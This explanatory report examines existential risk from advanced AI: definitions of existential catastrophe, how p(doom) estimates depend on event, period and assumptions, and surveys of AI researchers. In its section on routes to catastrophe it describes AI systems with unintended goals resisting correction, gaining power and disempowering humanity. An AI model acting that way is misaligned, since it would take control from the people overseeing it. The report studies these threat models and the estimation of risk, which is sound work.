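# Existential risk from advanced AI: how it is estimated and how it is ranked against other risks

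## What existential risk is and why people rank such risks

An existential risk is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. The usual examples are asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Philosophers began to treat these dangers as a single subject around 2000, and much of the early work came out of Oxford. Forecasters, economists, charitable funders and some governments have since taken it up. They want to know how likely each catastrophe is and which should be the priority for new funding and for people choosing careers.

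### What counts as an existential catastrophe

*Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. The scope can be personal, local or global. The harm can be endurable, so that the victims recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, so that they die or permanently lose any chance of the life they hoped for. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom classed existential risks as both global and terminal, because the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

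Bostrom later tightened the wording, most prominently in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, to require that the extinction be premature and that the lost potential be potential for desirable development. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why a definition needs the word "premature". Her reason is that the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does, and a species that lasted as long as physics allowed would have suffered no catastrophe that bears on a decision.

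Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens that destruction. When people put a number on the risk, they are estimating the probability that the catastrophe happens within a stated period, such as this century. People often leave out the period, which makes their numbers impossible to compare.

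Ord classifies the catastrophes by the kind of world that humanity ends up stuck in.

- **Extinction** leaves a world without people. One of Bostrom's examples is an engineered virus that combines high mortality with a long latency, so that it could travel far before anyone noticed.
- **Unrecovered collapse** leaves people but no civilisation. After an all-out nuclear war, say, scattered survivors live in stone-age conditions and their descendants never rebuild. Few specialists think this likely. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of the dangers from AI, give it an extremely low probability, and Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, knew of no solid account of how a war with the arsenals of the time could end civilisation permanently.
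- **Unrecoverable dystopia** leaves civilisation standing but in a terrible form. Permanent disempowerment, humanity's loss of control over its own future, is the version that matters most for AI. Imagine that AI systems have come to run the factories, the armies and the courts, and that people, though alive, can no longer vote, strike or fight their way back into charge.

Neither Bostrom nor Ord limits "humanity" strictly to *Homo sapiens*. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by Convergence Analysis, quotes both. Bostrom thought it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed too much to interbreed with present-day people, and Ord wanted "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that people create. The definitions therefore leave open whether AI systems replacing humanity would be an existential catastrophe. That would depend on what the systems were like and what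 they did with the future, so two people can agree on every fact about such a scenario and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

Even a conventional world war, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not count as existential in Bostrom's scheme, because humanity could eventually recover. Forecasters usually call such recoverable disasters global catastrophes, and a common threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity. Grey and Segerie use roughly that figure and give the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as an example. But that was 3 to 6 per cent of the roughly 1.8 billion people then alive, so even the worst pandemic of the twentieth century fell short of the threshold.

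*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes the whole scheme for demoting mass suffering, since it classes violence on a planetary scale as a mere "catastrophe" and excludes genocide by definition. Bostrom had written that calling a risk endurable does not mean calling it acceptable. But in the same paper he described the world wars and the great plagues, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and readers understandably took offense. The critics are right that a ranking of existential risks is not a ranking of everything terrible. A danger can be at the bottom of such a list, or missing from it, and still deserve a great deal of money and effort.

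### How advanced AI is supposed to cause one

Writers describe several routes to an existential catastrophe from AI. One is loss of control, in which developers build a system whose goals differ from the ones they intended, and the system is capable enough to resist correction and gain power in pursuit of those goals. Bostrom's 2002 example was a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Another route is misuse, where a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen that they could not have made unaided. A third is concentration of power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A small group whose AI did all that work would not need anyone's consent, and its regime might never fall. Grey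 and Segerie expect most real cases to combine these routes. People disagree about how probable each route is, and this report is mainly about the methods for estimating that.

### Macrostrategy, effective altruism and cause prioritisation

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with funding for three years. Its first big project was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history he admits is partial, that AI became the institute's main focus more or less by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew so much that it became a separate book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014.

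The institute called its broadest work macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect the very long-term future of humanity. A typical question is whether civilisation should develop powerful technology quickly for its benefits, or go slower and make it safer. Macrostrategists look especially for what they call crucial considerations, facts or arguments that would radically change the value of a plan. Sandberg compares finding one to discovering that you have been holding the map upside down. He says the term "macrostrategy" emerged only in the institute's later years. Bostrom (2016), in a talk called *Macrostrategy*, used it for the problem of choosing actions by their long-term consequences.

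The institute did not last. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, and it closed on 16 April 2024. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports that its farewell statement mentioned "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty. The work has moved to small independent groups. 80,000 Hours, in *Macrostrategy research*, guesses that only dozens of people do it full time with a focus on AI. (80,000 Hours is a careers adviser that steers people towards this kind of work, so it has a stake in calling the field neglected.)

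Much of the demand for rankings comes from effective altruism, a movement Ord helped to start. He describes it as people aspiring to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. It developed around global health, where he had noticed that some programmes achieve far more per dollar than others. If the best programme does a hundred times as much good as an ordinary one, a donor who picks the ordinary one does 1 per cent of the good the money could have done. Sandberg likewise says that failing to prioritise can easily lose 99 per cent of the possible benefit.

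Cause prioritisation applies the same reasoning to whole problems, such as malaria and AI risk, to find where extra resources would do the most good. This comparison is much harder, because health economists can run trials of two malaria programmes and count the deaths in each, but nobody can run a trial of averting a catastrophe that has never happened. In *Dreaming in millennia*, Roland Wenzlhuemer describes a donor who can either buy mosquito nets and save several hundred lives in the coming year, or pay for research into AI safety and save no one today. He doubts that any moral arithmetic can connect an act now with its consequences thousands of years away. His doubt applies most strongly to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, and less to someone who fears a catastrophe within a few decades and cares mainly about the people who would die in it.

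### Probability as degree of belief

An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires. There are no past human extinctions to count, and near misses are only of limited help in estimating the risk. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough. But B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent the captain also needed, and Arkhipov refused. Ord, who tells the story, thinks a nuclear strike would most likely have led to full-scale war, but grants that the captain might not have followed through. The records don't contain a frequency from which to calculate how probable nuclear war was that day.

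Probability in this field therefore means degree of belief, or subjective probability, which is how strongly a person expects something given their evidence. Someone who puts a catastrophe at 20 per cent expects it as strongly as they would expect to draw a red ball, blind, from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are red. People in AI circles informally call a person's own estimate their "p(doom)".

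A subjective probability can be reasonable even if the feared event turns out to be impossible. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because nobody could be sure at the time, and people can only act on what they know when they decide.

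An estimate can therefore change because the danger itself has changed or because scientists have learned more about it. Ord gives an example of each from climate change. Efforts to cut emissions have kept them lower than they would otherwise have been, which reduced the danger. Over the same years, the UN's climate panel narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees to between 2.5 and 4, because scientists had learned that the worst outcomes were less likely than they had feared. When a published estimate of AI risk changes, it helps to ask which of these reasons explains it.

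### Expected value

People use expected value to make decisions based on probabilities. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

A cyclist has a £600 bicycle and a cheap lock. From the look of the street and what the neighbours say, she estimates a 5 per cent chance of theft this year, so her expected loss is 5 per cent of £600, or £30. A better lock costs £20 and would, she thinks, cut the chance to 1 per cent and the expected loss to £6. That reduces her expected loss by £24, so the lock is barely worth buying. A £50 lock that made theft impossible would reduce her expected loss by £30, so it is not worth buying, even though it offers the best protection.

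The expected loss of £30 is a way to weigh the outcomes rather than a forecast, since she will lose either £600 or nothing. It also depends on what she counts as a loss. If she would lose her job without the bicycle, £600 is too low a figure and the £50 lock may be well worth buying. Both points are much more troublesome when the possible loss is humanity's future.

### Why anyone wants a number

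Bostrom's paper of 2002 shows how far one can get without numbers. He listed the ways in which humanity might die out suddenly, roughly in order of probability, and said that he meant the order as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. The fourth entry was a badly programmed superintelligence, the fifth an engineered pathogen, and asteroids came tenth. A reader can disagree with the order, but cannot tell from it whether the first danger is twice as probable as the fourth or a thousand times, and a funder with money to divide between them would need to know. (Tastes have changed, too. When Ord reviewed four of the biggest risks two decades later he chose climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI.)

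Probability alone would not settle the funder's question either. Bostrom noted that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if it is substantial and if human action can change it. The cyclist needed to know the chance of theft, how much a lock would lower it and the price of the lock, and ranking catastrophes takes the same sort of information. Suppose, with invented figures, that one catastrophe has a 1 per cent probability this century and that a billion dollars would cut the risk by a tenth, or 0.1 percentage points. Another has a probability of only 0.1 per cent, but a hundred million dollars would halve it, a cut of 0.05 percentage points. The first risk is ten times as large, but each dollar spent on the second removes five times as much risk.

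For AI, all of these quantities are uncertain. Writing them down as numbers makes disagreements easier to see, although it does not improve the evidence behind them. Two people who both call the risk "serious" may find that one means 1 per cent and the other 50 per cent, or that they agree about the risk but disagree about whether research can reduce it.

To rank existential risks, analysts first choose which event and period to consider. They then estimate the probability from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, chains of separately judged steps and the frequency of past disasters. They have to combine the conflicting answers and judge how far to trust them before valuing any reduction in the risk, first for people alive today and then for future generations. After that, they can compare causes by what an extra dollar achieves, and compare the ranking with the choices that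 funders, advisers and governments have made.

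## Choosing exactly what to estimate

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Financial Express noted that this was his personal view, not a forecast by Anthropic, and that he considered the risk from present models low. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as worrying about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from AI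 systems that improve themselves.

The next day the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about the same prediction. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" and 1 per cent "very foolish", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Someone who can't estimate a risk seems poorly placed to rule out 1 per cent, but he probably means that we know too little about something unprecedented to justify any extreme number. In an earlier interview, covered in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said that the chance of AI taking control from people was very likely above 1 per cent and below 99. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) summarises a Guardian interview in which he said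 that people would not board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious. He offers the figure as a warning, so it isn't suited to detailed calculation.

Hubinger and Hinton were at least estimating the same event over the same period, but most of the figures in circulation differ in one or both. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 per cent, Elon Musk at around 20 and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25, all as p(doom). He also warns that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. An estimate depends on the event and the period, whether the forecaster takes it as given that someone builds advanced AI, how much effort at prevention they assume, and which deaths they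 attribute to AI.

### The event

Killing everyone would be hard, whereas permanent disempowerment would not require any deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some other mechanism to kill the survivors.

"Extinction or disempowerment" includes every extinction scenario as well as futures in which people survive without control, so its probability can't be lower than that of extinction alone and may be much higher. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped create the training method that made ChatGPT possible, estimated several outcomes separately. He gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems that don't share our values govern the world. He also gave a 20 per cent chance that most humans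 die, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future, within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. (A diagram in Grey and Segerie's review illustrates his views.) He said that his figure might be 33 per cent one day and 66 the next without any new evidence.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), however, lists Christiano at 50 per cent for human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. That is more than double his own figure for even half of humanity dying from any cause. The paper's footnote defines p(doom) as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes", a much wider event than extinction. There was a similar mismatch in September 2026, when Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk"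 of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline mentions extinction, but Christiano described a loss of control and gave no number.

The wider event is also easy to underestimate, because people tend to imagine a disaster and then ask whether humanity recovers. Sienicki and Sienicki guard against this by splitting the total in two. The first part is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe multiplied by the probability that it ends in extinction, permanent collapse or permanent disempowerment. The second is the probability of reaching one of those outcomes without such a catastrophe, for instance by handing over decisions bit by bit until nobody can take them back. They give no numbers. As an illustration, suppose the catastrophe has a probability of 20 per cent and a quarter of such catastrophes end in one of those outcomes, which makes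 the first part 5 per cent. If gradual disempowerment adds 4 per cent, the total is 9 per cent, and a forecaster who considered only disasters would miss nearly half of it.

Other questions use lower thresholds. The common threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of a tenth of humanity, now about 800 million people. A threshold of a million deaths is 800 times lower, and COVID-19 passed it within a year. Scribner reproduces a chart of experts' estimates in which the probability of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 is 21.5 per cent. This is about twice Hubinger's minimum, over a period half as long, but the two estimates are compatible because a catastrophic harm can leave nearly everyone alive.

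### The period

Coxon said "by the end of the decade", which is roughly 2030. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the estimate as more than 10 per cent "this decade" in its summary, but correctly gives the period as the next ten years in the body.

Two people can also seem to disagree only because their estimates cover different periods. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* contrasts Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm with a claim by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI has a 0 per cent chance of destroying the world by 2030. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in 2035 could accept both. The two men do disagree about whether such numbers deserve any attention. In Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen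 Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Huang objects that a prediction isn't scientific just because a scientist makes it, and Hinton replies that nobody can calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed. Huang is right that Hinton's number didn't come from research, but neither did his own, and his company profits from fast AI development.

Many questions have no date at all. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2. Nobody can convert these figures into a probability for the next decade, but they do set a limit. AI killing everyone by 2036 is one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction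 or disempowerment at some point, so a consistent person can't think it more likely than the whole. At least half of the 1,321 researchers who answered gave 5 per cent or less for the broad, undated event. They were therefore committed to 5 per cent or less for Hubinger's narrow, dated one, and their disagreement with him is larger than the gap between 5 and 10 suggests. (They answered three years before he did, and may have changed their minds.)

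### Converting from one period to another

Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in every decade. The total risk over several decades is less than the sum of the risks for each decade, because a catastrophe can only strike a world that has survived so far. Of 100 possible worlds, 10 are lost in the first decade and a tenth of the remaining 90, or 9, are lost in the second, for a total of 19 rather than 20. In general, if the hazard rate (the probability of the event in one period given that it has not yet happened) is a constant *h*, the risk over *n* periods is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 10 per cent per decade, the risk over the 75 years or so to 2100 is 1 − 0.9^7.5, or about 55 per cent, whereas multiplying 10 per cent by 7.5 would give 75 per cent.

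The hazard may not be constant, however. Many people who fear AI expect one dangerous transition, when AI systems first become capable enough to take over. If humanity gets through that transition with AI it can trust, the danger may largely pass. In that case the risk over 75 years stays near 10 per cent. The table compares these cases with two others.

| Hazard over time | Risk over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 50 years | Over 75 years |
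|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 10% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| 10% in the first decade, then half the previous rate in each decade | 10% | 17% | 18% | 19% |
| 10% in one transition during the first decade, then none | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| None for 30 years, then 10% in every decade | 0% | 0% | 19% | 38% |

The ten-year risk is identical in the first three rows, so readers can infer very little about the risk over the century from a ten-year estimate unless the forecaster also describes how the hazard changes over time. A century estimate is just as ambiguous about the risk in any one decade. If the hazard is constant, a 10 per cent risk by 2100 is only about 1.4 per cent per decade.

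The estimated hazard can also fall because people learn. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to be dangerous, with a hazard of 20 per cent per decade. Their estimate of the risk for the first decade is 10 per cent. If humanity survives that decade, the safe hypothesis becomes somewhat more probable, and their estimate for the second drops to 8.9 per cent, although nothing about AI itself has changed. Over 75 years their estimate is about 41 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if the risk had stayed at 10 per cent per decade.

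At a constant rate, a 10 per cent risk over ten years amounts to only 3 or 4 per cent by about 2030, so the newspaper's "this decade" made Hubinger's claim roughly three times as strong. Hinton's figure was still 10 per cent in September 2026, but the risk it implies per decade had roughly tripled. ZME Science gives his older estimate as 10 per cent over 30 years, or about 3.5 per cent per decade at a constant rate, while the September estimate covers a single decade. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) that he told the BBC he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer.

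### Whether someone builds advanced AI

Some estimates assume that advanced AI arrives, and others include the chance that it doesn't. Multiplying the first kind by the probability that someone builds it in the period gives the second. One forecaster might be 90 per cent sure that advanced AI will exist by 2050 and think it would then have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by that date. Another might put only 15 per cent on its arrival, but 60 per cent on catastrophe if it comes. Their overall estimates are both 9 per cent, although they disagree about both probabilities. If a company unveiled such a system tomorrow, the first forecaster's estimate would rise only to about 10 per cent, while the second's would rise to about 60.

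Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the condition in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their near-certainty applies only if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods. A reader who expects governments to ban such systems could agree with them and still think extinction unlikely. International Business Times wrongly describes Hinton's 10 per cent, Hubinger's figure, Amodei's range and Yudkowsky's near-certainty as "different numbers on the same claim". Yudkowsky's estimate depends on a condition that Hubinger does not state, and Amodei was talking about a different event.

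A condition can also set when an estimate's period starts. Christiano's ten years begin when powerful AI exists, so if that happened in 2050, his period would end in 2060, long after Hubinger's.

### How hard people try to prevent it

Optimists in the Los Angeles Times article point to the Y2K computer bug and other feared disasters that never came, and credit people, companies and governments with fixing problems as they emerged. If they are right, a forecast that ignored those efforts would have greatly overestimated the chance of disaster, though it could still have been a good reason to fix the problems.

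Christiano's estimate of a 22 per cent chance of a takeover takes into account the efforts he realistically expects people to make to avoid it. He would say about 50 per cent if they made no effort. He admits that "no effort" is hard to define, since a company that wants a product people can trust will do some safety work anyway. The expert estimates in Scribner's chart assume that the world continues on its current path. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of an audience at Harvard. The survey adapted the 2023 question and added the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, far above the researchers' 5 per cent. The added word may explain some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, and answered more than two years after the researchers.

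Funders need to know which kind of estimate they are using. The gap between Christiano's 50 and 22 is his estimate of the combined effect of all the expected work, so it doesn't measure how much one more grant would add.

### Which deaths count as AI's

An estimate of the risk from AI should specify whether it counts deaths from other technologies that AI helped develop. Hinton's list of ways AI might kill everyone, in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), includes designing "very nasty viruses", and if a terrorist released such a virus, the deaths could be attributed to either AI or biology. It is unclear whether Hubinger's figure covers such a case because, as MyJoyOnline reported, he did not explain how AI would wipe people out. Amodei has been clearer. His 10 to 25 per cent, for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, combines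 the risk of the model itself going wrong with the risk from people, organisations and states. Christiano divides his 20 per cent for most humans dying into 11 percentage points from an AI takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war, but if AI sped up some other technology that then killed us, he would not call that death "from AI".

Even if analysts agree on how much AI raises the danger of pandemics, they can rank the two risks differently depending on whether they count an AI-designed pandemic as an AI risk or a pandemic risk. Suppose the probability of an existential catastrophe is 2 per cent from an AI takeover, 2 per cent from a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, and 1 per cent from any other pandemic, ignoring the small chance that more than one happens. If analysts classify by what kills people, pandemics rank first, with 3 per cent against 2 for AI. If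 they classify by whether AI was necessary, AI ranks first, with 4 per cent against 1 for pandemics. If AI researchers use the second rule and biologists the first, adding their estimates counts the AI-designed pandemic twice and gives a total of 7 per cent instead of 5.

If a catastrophe counts as AI risk whenever AI was necessary for it, almost any engineered pandemic will count as AI risk once every laboratory uses AI. The estimate for biological risk will then fall to almost nothing, even though no one is safer from disease. It is better for a ranking to list AI-assisted pandemics separately, because a funder can reduce that risk through work on either AI or biology.

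### A checklist for reading a p(doom)

Hubinger named the event, the period and whose opinion it was, which is more than most people do. For any such figure, it helps to ask:

1. What exactly happens? Does everyone die, do most people die, or do people survive without control?
2. By what date? If there is none, when does the clock start and stop?
3. Does the danger continue at the same rate, or does it come mostly in one transition?
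4. Does the figure assume that someone builds advanced AI?
5. Does it include the efforts people will probably make to prevent the catastrophe?
6. Does it include people using AI to do harm, and wars or pandemics that AI makes worse?
7. Are these the speaker's own words or a reporter's paraphrase, and did the speaker call the number a guess?

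## Surveying AI researchers

Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton chose to speak in public, and people who volunteer a p(doom) may hold stronger views than colleagues who keep quiet. Interviews don't solve this problem. After Coxon resigned, the non-profit Palisade Research released videos of twelve current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say.

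A survey can do better by fixing the list of people in advance and asking everyone on it. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, though it didn't publish the results of the last round until September 2026. Journalists who write that AI researchers see a 5 per cent chance of extinction are often citing one of these surveys.

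### From a mailing list to a percentage

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round of the survey. The sampling frame, the list from which participants were drawn, consisted of people who had published in the previous year at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It could therefore include a doctoral student with a single paper on image compression, but not an engineer at OpenAI who publishes nothing.

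The team then wrote to everyone whose address it could find, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. Grace answers critics of the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she explains how she tried to keep the replies representative. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, since a message about extinction might have attracted worried researchers and put off the rest. AI Impacts also paid participants about $50 each and sent many reminders, so that busy or indifferent researchers would answer too.

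Each respondent saw only some of the questions, chosen at random. This kept the survey short and made it possible to test the effect of wording. If two random groups answer slightly different versions of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would allow, the cause must be the wording rather than the people.

The last step is to turn thousands of answers into one figure. Suppose five researchers give 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent. The median, the answer in the middle, is 5. The mean, the total divided by five, is 16.2. If the most worried researcher changes her answer from 60 to 90, the mean rises to 22.2 and the median stays at 5. The original five answers are invented, but their median and mean match the 2023 results for the general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

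The median describes a typical researcher. The mean gives weight to a worried minority, which is useful if they know something the others don't, but a flaw if they estimated carelessly. Readers should know which one they are looking at, but *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) gave the "mean prediction" as 5 per cent, less than a third of the true mean.

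### What the four rounds found

In 2016 the researchers imagined a future with "high-level machine intelligence", defined in the surveys as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100 per cent probability between five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 20 per cent for "extremely good" and 5 per cent for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. When AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, the median for "extremely good" had fallen to 10 per cent, while the median for "extremely bad" was still 5 per cent.

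Many researchers saw a real chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5 per cent. Of the pessimists, 59 per cent gave an extremely good outcome a chance of at least 5 per cent.

The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the fullest account of the latest round. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, using the same six venues, and got 2,052 replies. It discarded nearly a quarter of them because it had invited those people by mistake, which left the 1,580 in the title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. On the general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of that question, 51 per cent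 of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent in fourteen months, but opinion changed much less than that. The mean rose by only about an eighth, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Pooling the same three versions for 2023 shows that about 47 per cent of respondents had already given 10 per cent or more. Hardly anyone answers 6, 7 or 8, so a shift of fewer than one respondent in twenty was enough to bring the share at 10 or above past one half and move the median from 5 to 10.

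The answers were also 21 months old when the results were published. According to Portfolio, the survey warns that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. The sample is therefore losing some of the people who know the newest systems best.

Researchers who give these numbers don't necessarily share the public's fears. In 2023, 55 per cent of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and in answer to an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Both results are compatible with a median of 10 per cent, because a person can take a danger seriously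 and still worry more about something else. The AI Impacts respondents were more concerned about deepfakes and other false information than about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In the latest round, 83 per cent called such false information a substantial or extreme concern.

### The people who did not answer

In 2023, 85 per cent of the researchers who received the invitation did not take the survey, and in the latest round about 90 per cent did not. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently from those who took it.

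A modest difference between the people who replied and those who didn't would lower the headline median. In 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5 per cent. If only 48 per cent of the people who didn't reply would have done so, the median for everyone on the list would have been below 5 per cent. For the median to be zero, over half of the people who didn't reply would have had to answer exactly zero, while at most 36 per cent of respondents did.

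AI Impacts replies that a 15 per cent response rate is normal for a survey sent to so many specialists. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4 per cent. About 95 per cent of those who answered any of the questions finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit on reaching the alarming ones. AI Impacts argues that more would have quit there if many researchers were avoiding the subject. Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part, but there are few of them. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

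Some biases may instead lower the risk estimates. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did reply gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women were also less likely to reply, and expected less extreme outcomes of both kinds, but they make up only about a tenth of the people on the list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that such surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

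Grace has good evidence against the charge that worried researchers flooded the survey. The best of it comes from respondents who had barely thought about the matter and had discussed it a few times at most. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to sound an alarm, and their median was also 5 per cent. But if people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may depend very little on expertise.

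### How much the wording matters

In January 2024 *Scientific American* ran a critique titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which suggested that the survey leaned towards alarm. The 2023 answers allow a partial test of this, because Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophe in four ways. Every respondent got the question about long-run effects and one of the other three, chosen at random.

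| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, assuming it exists, has an "extremely bad" effect in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

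AI Impacts argues that the finding is robust, since each version produced a median of 5 or 10 per cent. The team had also tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. Half of the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, so it did not steer everyone to that topic from the start.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the wording alone produced the result. The smaller differences are harder to defend. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the figures in the third row of the table should be lower than those in the second, but they are slightly higher. A four-point gap between samples of this size could be chance, but people are also known to judge a specific story more probable than the vaguer event that contains it, and "human inability to control" AI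 suggests such a story.

The means differ more than the medians. The mean was 9 per cent for an extremely bad long-run effect and 16.2 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, although most people would regard extinction as one kind of extremely bad effect. The format of the questions probably matters. The first question asked respondents to divide 100 per cent between five outcomes, so they could give more to the worst only by taking points from the better ones. The second asked about a single outcome, so they could write any number. A funder who used the mean could nearly double the estimated risk by switching from the first question to the second.

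A survey by Zhang and colleagues also gives some reason for caution. In 2019 they asked researchers the question about long-run effects, and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2 per cent, less than half the figure in any AI Impacts round for which that answer is known.
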